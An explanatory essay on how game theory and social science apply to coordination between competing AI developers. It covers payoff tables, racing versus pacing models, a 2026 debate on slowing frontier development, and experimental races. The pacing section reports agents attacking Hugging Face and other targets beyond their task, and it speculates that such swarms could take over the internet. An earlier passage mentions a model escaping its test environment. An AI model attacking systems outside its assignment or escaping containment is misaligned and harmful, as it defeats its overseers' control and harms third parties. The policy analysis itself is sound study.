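# Psychology, sociology and game theory as aids to coordination between AI developers

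## What AI developers would have to coordinate on, and the concepts needed

Coordination between AI developers is any arrangement, written or tacit, by which companies competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) bring their choices about safety and speed into line. These companies often say they would test for longer or release later if they could count on their rivals to do the same. Social scientists have long studied similar situations, from pollution to arms races, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI.

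The main parties are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and China has several of its own. Their staff are also a party, because researchers who can do this work are scarce and can leave for a competitor, so employers have to care what they think of the company's conduct. Governments decide what companies may do and what they may lawfully agree among themselves, but they also have a stake in the contest, because the American and Chinese governments both want their own companies ahead. An agreement among companies can therefore fail because a government prefers speed. Governments may also fail to reach or keep an agreement with each other because neither can check what the other's laboratories are doing.

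Incident reporting is probably the least demanding thing developers could agree on. A company that tells its rivals and the authorities how a model escaped its test environment suffers some embarrassment, but everyone else learns how to prevent the same kind of escape. Shared testing is more demanding because outside testers need access to unreleased models and related secrets. Common safety standards are conditions that a model must meet before its developer trains it further or releases it. Meeting them costs money and sometimes reduces performance. The speed of development is the hardest thing to agree on. Developers can race, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work, or pace, which means developing capabilities no faster than safety work advances. A developer that paces alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't.

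### Racing and restraint as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its simplest models have two players with two options each. Here the players are developers A and B, and each can hold back or race. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, and it can include profit, safety and anything else that player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

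The prisoner's dilemma is the bleakest of the games that people apply to AI:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3 each. This is the only equilibrium, and promises don't change it. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 2 more by racing than by holding back, compared with 1 more if B races.

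The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that races past a restrained rival now gets less (3) than it would from mutual restraint (4), perhaps because its managers fear what a hastily built system would do. Each developer's best reply is to do what the other does, so there are two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they hold back. They may still fail to reach it because each doubts that the other will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that sincerely wants the safer outcome, but puts the probability of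 its rival's restraint at 60 per cent, will race.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual racing is now the worst result for both developers, as it would be if it led to a disaster that harmed both. Each wants to race if the other yields and to yield if the other races, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one races and the other yields. Each developer prefers the one in which it races, and might try to secure it by making its racing look irreversible, for instance by signing data-centre contracts it could pay for only on a fast schedule. If both do this, both race and get the worst result. Trusting the other to yield can hurt here, because with these numbers A should yield only if it thinks B is more likely to race than to yield.

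A remedy that works in one game can fail in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. Suppose a law or contract fines a developer 3 points for racing while its rival holds back. The payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 2, and holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. But the fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In a stag hunt, the payoffs are already good enough to sustain mutual restraint, but the developers lack assurance, meaning evidence about one another's plans and conduct. In chicken, they need a way to settle who gives way, or a rule that removes the reward for refusing.

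If it is unclear which game the developers are in, there is a reason to start with incentives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, while only some of the adjustments that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. But penalties need an authority with the power to impose them, whereas assuring developers that the others will cooperate may take no more than an exchange of visitors. Asking the developers won't settle which game they are in, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma could gain by bluffing "We would slow down if the others did", which a player in a stag hunt would say honestly.

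Game theory describes the incentives developers face, assuming that each party knows its own payoffs and acts on them. Psychologists study how people depart from that assumption, for instance by misreading a rival's motives or by punishing a cheat even when this harms them. Sociologists study the organisations and norms in which the choices arise, since a company is made up of a board, investors, managers and research teams who want different things. If a company were thinking of delaying a model by two months, a game theorist would ask what it would lose if its rival didn't delay. A psychologist would ask whether its executives overestimate the rival's eagerness to race. A sociologist would ask whose objection inside the company can stop a release, and what the profession would think of a firm that overrode it.

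### Five factors and four strategies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then all at OpenAI, gave the first full statement of the idea for AI companies. They start from the premise that companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers pay for safety, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI companies. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regulators can do little better, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Competition makes this worse. If first place is worth much more than second, a company that cuts safety work to gain speed lowers its rivals' expected rank, which gives them a reason to cut as well. Drug companies also profit from being early but have a better safety record,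 which Askell and colleagues think is most likely because regulation, liability and the market have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

Cooperation in their sense does not mean an end to competition. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and it may compete as hard as it likes on everything else. Call its payoff *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should then cooperate when

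*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five symbols gives one factor that favours cooperation.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Meaning for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | More confidence that the rival will cooperate |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | More to gain if both cooperate |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Less to lose by cooperating alone |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Less to gain by exploiting a cooperative rival |
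| Shared downside | *d* falls | More to lose if both defect |

The formula shows what a given measure does. Liability for harm lowers *c* and *d*. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise *a* and *b*. A close contest between two leading companies raises *c*, because a small cut in safety might then decide who comes first. The factors also reinforce one another. Better payoffs from cooperation make a rival more likely to cooperate, which is a reason to trust it, and a company that visibly trusts or distrusts its rival encourages the same in return.

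High trust is the least dependable of the five. Askell and colleagues note that it backfires in games such as chicken. It also backfires in the prisoner's dilemma above, where more trust raised the gain from racing. Trust strengthens the case for cooperating only when *a* − *c* is larger than *b* − *d*, as it is in the stag hunt.

Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from these factors. The first is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation, by correcting the beliefs that companies can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. This includes avoiding hostile talk about an AI race, because such talk can bring about a race. The second is to work together on shared research and engineering problems, such as common benchmarks, data for safety research or defences against faked media, as far as competition law allows. This work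 produces technical results and lets each company see what the others are working on.

The third strategy is to open more of AI development to oversight. A company might explain its release decisions, admit outside visitors to the laboratory or pay people who find flaws. Askell and colleagues favour each side opening up a little at a time, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. They do not want full transparency, because it would expose private data and systems that are easy to misuse. Their last strategy is to reward high safety standards and punish low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or privileges such as early access to new computing hardware. They think this, done well, would help with all five factors. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, this strategy matters most, because better information does not by itself reduce what a company gains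 by racing while others hold back.

These arguments rest on a model rather than data, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They assume that the first company to build a system gains at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that latecomers do better in many markets. They treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, although safety spending comes in degrees. Real companies can also defect without meaning to, or sign agreements so vague that nobody can tell a breach from compliance. But modelling only a single round of play makes the outlook too pessimistic, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection.

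### The 2026 debate on pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with other targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

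Amodei proposed three steps, none of which was a halt to training. First, each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be checked. The first step is meant to raise *p* in the formula, because a company that lets outsiders watch it gives its rivals a reason to trust it.

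In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he promised OpenAI would take in evaluators too. It reports that Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from public release. That would not address Amodei's first worry, because a model speeds up the building of its successor inside the company whether or not the public can use it. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters, without quoting him. Alberto also records that President Trump rejected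 a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

Another objection was about who made the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained commercial race would end badly but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader gives up less than the companies behind it in a slowdown that preserves their ranking.

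*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It turned from voluntary steps to law and named five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the proposals, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety, though Amodei proposed no figures for those levels. He held that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, which implies that he sees a prisoner's dilemma, or at least cannot rule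 one out.

Anthropic also took some measures alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next. Diario TI reports that Amodei called such measures experiments and not permanent commitments.

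They rest on a theory of influence that owes more to sociology than to game theory. Amodei calls it the "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for talent and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because rivals copy the speed along with the safety practices, and he finds even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

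Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), a second principle would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost". These are complaints about a low *p* and a low *b*. Shared standards address the first only if companies follow them and others can see that they do.

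The two companies differ most over enforcement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) observes that Amodei wants Congress to act through agencies with the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI doesn't explain the role of government or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Two developers could each report in good faith that they were below an agreed limit and still disagree about whether the other had crossed it.

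## When self-interested developers race and when they hold back

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on factors such as how dangerous the technology is and how quickly safety research advances. A two-by-two table takes these factors as given. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a game from them and derive the payoffs. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

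At every moment, each firm sees how far its rival has got and chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. It represents the state of research on making AI reliable, or how well institutions have prepared. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Even if that firm then pauses, the danger remains until safety catches up.

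Until a disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *a* and falls with its rival's at rate *b*. (These letters don't stand for the payoffs in Askell and colleagues' formula.) Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more if both advance equally. They discount future profit at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to go slowly is to avoid the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader stops at a distance it chooses and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance at speed *g*. Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, unlike a slowdown that preserves the ranking.

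The main theorem depends on the effective hazard, *h*. If the danger is the same everywhere above the safety line, *h* is the rate at which disasters occur. If the danger grows with distance from the line, *h* is the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the varying danger does.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms pacing for ever.
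- From there up to (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In an equilibrium of this model, each firm's choice depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the current state of safety. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, from any position the firms could reach.

### Where the two cutoffs come from

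Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, and the danger is the same everywhere above the line. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *n* and ends at hazard rate *h* is worth 1/(*r* − *n* + *h*) today. This formula is enough to work out every case.

If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 without risk, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1 but could end at any moment, so racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*).

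| Hazard *h* | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

If a discount rate of 3 corresponds to 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is 30 years and the three hazards are about 1, 3 and 4 per cent a year. Racing is still an equilibrium at 3 per cent a year, even though two firms that race for 20 years at that hazard have a 45 per cent chance of destroying themselves.

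The lower cutoff comes from the payoff a firm can secure whatever its rival does. A firm that races from a level start is never behind, so it alone determines the risk. Its profit is higher if the rival goes more slowly, so it can count on at least the payoff it would get if both raced. At *h* = 0.3 that is 0.435, more than the 0.4 from pacing, so no promise to pace would hold. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.5 to the growth of both firms' profits and exposes them to a hazard of only 0.3. Both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

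The upper cutoff depends on how a firm should respond to a rival that always races. A firm that is level or behind would only lose profit by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway and the risk doesn't fall. A firm in the lead can reduce the risk, but only while its lead lasts. While it paces, its own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, so its profit stays constant. Pacing would be worth 1/3 if the lead lasted forever, and racing is worth more than that when *h* is below 1. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth to escape a hazard of *h*, and the harm from its rival is the same either way. Above the cutoff, a leader gains from even a brief slowdown against a rival that never slows, so racing is no longer the best reply to racing.

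The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*b*. In the middle region between them, the firms could either race or hold back. This region is wide when each firm's progress takes a lot of business from the other, and it would disappear if their profits were independent.

The phrase "only racing" overstates this part of the theorem, which rules out permanent pacing from a level start. Other patterns, such as taking turns, could survive. Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome if *r* + *h* also exceeds (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* − *b*). In the example, *r* + *h* would have to exceed 5, but it is 3.3.

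### Why one firm's slowdown fails in the middle region

At *h* = 0.9, both firms would rather pace together than race together, as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races at once, its payoff is 0.345. If it paces until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.340, and it ends up giving up its lead for a short period of safety before the race resumes. If the rival stops racing when it draws level, their formula gives the leader 0.370.

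A leader that slows down loses much less if its rival keeps racing than it gains if the rival cooperates. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a leader that is unsure which kind of rival it faces, but these figures imply that it should slow down if it puts the chance of a cooperative rival above about 17 per cent. In the stag hunt with illustrative payoffs, the threshold was two thirds. It is lower here because the leader can go back to racing as soon as the rival fails to stop, whereas the players in a one-off game cannot revise their choice. This depends on the leader seeing the rival's progress at once, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built.

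A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race for ever, even if it is sure the rival would stop once level, because the benefits of joint pacing are too far off. The follower therefore has reason to hurry, since closing the gap makes stopping more attractive to the leader. In this model, close competitors find it easier to pace together, whereas Askell and colleagues feared that a close contest would tempt companies to cut corners. Both can be right because Askell and colleagues consider a company trying to come first, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously in a race with no end.

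Whether firms race also depends on where they start relative to the safety line. If two equally advanced firms have already passed it, pacing means stopping until safety catches up. At *h* = 0.9, on the scale where a unit of time is 30 years, they would wait at most just under four years. If safety needed longer than that, both would race, because the profit lost by waiting would outweigh the prospect of safe growth later. Two firms that would have paced from a safe start may therefore race if they start too far past the safety line.

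Retaliation can sustain a pacing agreement only if both firms already have a reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far, so each firm can threaten to race forever if the other ever departs from the agreed pace. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, that threat is credible, and it sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth more to both firms than racing. Below the lower cutoff, the threat doesn't deter either firm because both prefer to race.

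### What moves firms from racing to pacing

If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, safety advances at four fifths of the maximum speed of development. The cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, which puts *h* = 0.3 in the middle region. Pacing is now worth 1/(3 − 0.8) = 0.455, while racing is still worth 0.435. The danger hasn't changed, but a firm that stays level with safety now grows nearly as fast as one that races, so it gives up less by being cautious. With a constant hazard, the same firms would also pass the upper cutoff if *g* rose above 0.85.

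A higher hazard favours pacing because racing firms are more likely to lose everything. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs, so the regions are the same for patient and impatient firms. Patience matters when the hazard grows as capability pulls ahead of safety, because the worst risks of a race then come late and a patient firm gives them more weight.

In the more realistic case where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even as the speed of safety research approaches the maximum speed of development. This is because that distance grows so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up. Funding safety research could therefore make pacing possible, but firms might still choose to race.

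Progress on safety could also make developers go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up and lowers the danger at every later stage. When safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent, but three competing laboratories raise the share of computing they spend on capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, which cancels part of the safety gain. The same happens when a rule makes every laboratory spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety, up from 5. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but with the same spending on safety, a common limit on capability research would reduce it to 4 per cent.

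The two models differ in what safety work does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the threshold below which development is harmless, so firms that stay below the threshold can go faster without danger. Gan's model has no such threshold, and more safety knowledge makes each month of delay more useful but also leaves less danger for the delay to remove. Which model is more realistic depends on whether researchers can establish that an AI system below a given level of capability is safe.

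### Races with a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh leave open which equilibrium firms would reach when both exist. Han, Pereira and colleagues (*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, 2019) offer one answer from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best reply. They simulate a population of 100 players that meet in races, with a small benefit for each step and a large prize for finishing first. Some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some are conditional cooperators that start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe players work *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

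If the prize is near, it far outweighs all other payoffs. With the prize valued at 1 and winnings measured per unit of time, two safe players get 1/2 each. An unsafe player that meets a safe one always finishes first and gets *s*(1 − *p*) on average, while the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players get half of *s*(1 − *p*) each. Players are therefore better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safety spreads by imitation only if safe players do better on average than unsafe ones when each is equally likely to meet either type, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

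For players that gain 50 per cent in speed by cutting corners, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe behaviour takes over although everyone would do better without it. Han and colleagues find that 81 per cent of the population is unsafe at a disaster risk of 75 per cent, but almost none is at 90 per cent. From 33 to 67 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 per cent, it is a stag hunt, and the population still drifts towards cutting corners because a safe player that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. The thresholds are so high partly because the disaster harms only the player that caused it.

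Conditional cooperation doesn't help when the prize is near, because a player that starts safely has already fallen behind by the time it reacts to an unsafe rival. When the prize is so distant that the steady benefits of each step matter more, conditional cooperators reduce unsafe behaviour even if outsiders rarely detect it. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and weaken safety, because the players would behave as if the prize were near.

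The most pessimistic result concerns the last moment of the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, considers two players that could each be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and the first mover wins its value, *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of *D*. If the second mover gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

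first mover: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

second mover: −(1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *qV* is larger than *I*, however bad the disaster would be. Suppose *q* = 0.5, *D* = 10 and *I* = 1. Deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 12, but going first beats going second if *V* is above 2. At *V* = 6, a player expects to lose 3 by going first and 5 by going second, so it deploys anyway. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The region widens as *D* grows, and at *D* = 100 it runs from 2 to 102.

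The cancellation depends on leaving out the case in which neither player deploys and both get 0. Each player assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. But the assumption rules out a rival stopping in response, which Fudenberg and Koh's middle region depends on. Tan shows that danger alone won't deter a player that considers its rival's deployment inevitable, so anyone trying to arrange a slowdown could try to change that belief.

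Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, derive a similar trap from a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When there are few firms, they expect to gain from AGI. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. The paper also finds that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on risk changes direction at the critical number of firms. Below that number, more money or computing power can make development safer because firms devote some of it to safety. Restricting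 computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may also hold back from entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature deployment is more likely when moving first brings an advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar.

### More than two firms

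The harm from rivalry persists when more firms join the race, and it generally grows. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Han and colleagues' model, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player that wins the race, so unsafe behaviour spreads over a wider range of risks.

Gan quantifies the effect for laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. The race runs from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

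| | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three under a common limit | 69 | 6% |
| Three under a common limit, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories race at that speed. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more informative than the levels. Even these comparisons depend on the table's assumption that the total danger at a given common speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, though the total risk still rises in every case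 Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

The benefit of restraint by a single company is less robust. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to safer, slower development can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or not, where *N* is the number of laboratories. Otherwise they speed up. With two laboratories they always slow down, but with three the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with five more than fifteen times. Restraint that works between two leading laboratories could therefore fail among five. Gan also calculates that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

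### Disputed risk

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms share a correct view of the danger. Real developers disagree about it, and this undermines pacing more than adding firms does. In the example with *g* = 0.5, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 expects more from racing than from pacing, whatever its rival does, so it races. A rival that believes the hazard is 0.9 would prefer joint pacing, but at that hazard its best reply to a firm that always races is to race too. One optimistic firm is thus enough to make both race, even if it is wrong about the hazard. Developers may therefore have to agree on how to measure risk before they can agree on speed.

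Doubts about a rival's judgement have a similar effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and the rival may not be rational. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

Tan also lets each player believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. The risk of disaster then no longer cancels out of the comparison, and it becomes a reason to deploy first. If a player puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, going first appears to cut the expected loss by a tenth of *D*. With *D* = 10 and *I* = 1, that saving alone covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The worse it thinks a disaster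 would be, the more eager it is to deploy. Two companies that both fear the technology can each reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being safer.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs the firms their future profits but harms nobody else. They note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took wider losses into account. This strengthens the case for restraint but also shows the limits of what an agreement between firms could achieve.

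At *h* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, racing gives each firm 0.435 instead of 0.4, a joint gain of about 0.07. If a disaster also imposes a loss *X* on the public, the expected loss, discounted at the same rate, is *X* × 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09*X*. Racing is then bad for society as a whole if *X* is above 0.77. If a unit of time is 30 years, this threshold equals about 23 years of one firm's initial profits. For a company that starts with profits of $10 billion a year, that is a public loss of about $230 billion, far less than the catastrophes its own executives warn about would cost.

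The two firms would still both prefer to race. Better communication or mutual trust would not help, because they have no coordination problem to solve, and they would have no reason to choose pacing even if they could sign a binding agreement. Gan's common limit has the same gap, since it maximises what the laboratories stand to gain and ignores losses to anyone else. An agreement among the firms can do much to slow the race when the risk is high enough to frighten them, but when the risk falls mainly on other people, someone has to change the firms' payoffs first, for instance by making them liable for the harm.

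## How people behave in experimental races, and whether companies would do the same

Models of an AI race assume that players work out their best reply or copy whoever is doing well. Experimenters can check this by having volunteers play a race for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people recruited online to act as companies competing in pairs for "technological supremacy", and analysed data from 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could then see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

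In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or the two split it if they were level. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

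Playing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent risk.

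### What the players stood to gain

Suppose each player picks one option and sticks to it for nine rounds. Two Safe players earn 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Safe player earns 5.4 points from the rounds and none of the prize. The Unsafe player earns 21.6 from the rounds and wins the whole prize, but keeps the total of 121.6 only if there is no setback. Two Unsafe players earn 68 points each, which they also keep only if there is no setback.

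| Expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have nothing to gain from an agreement to pace themselves when the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

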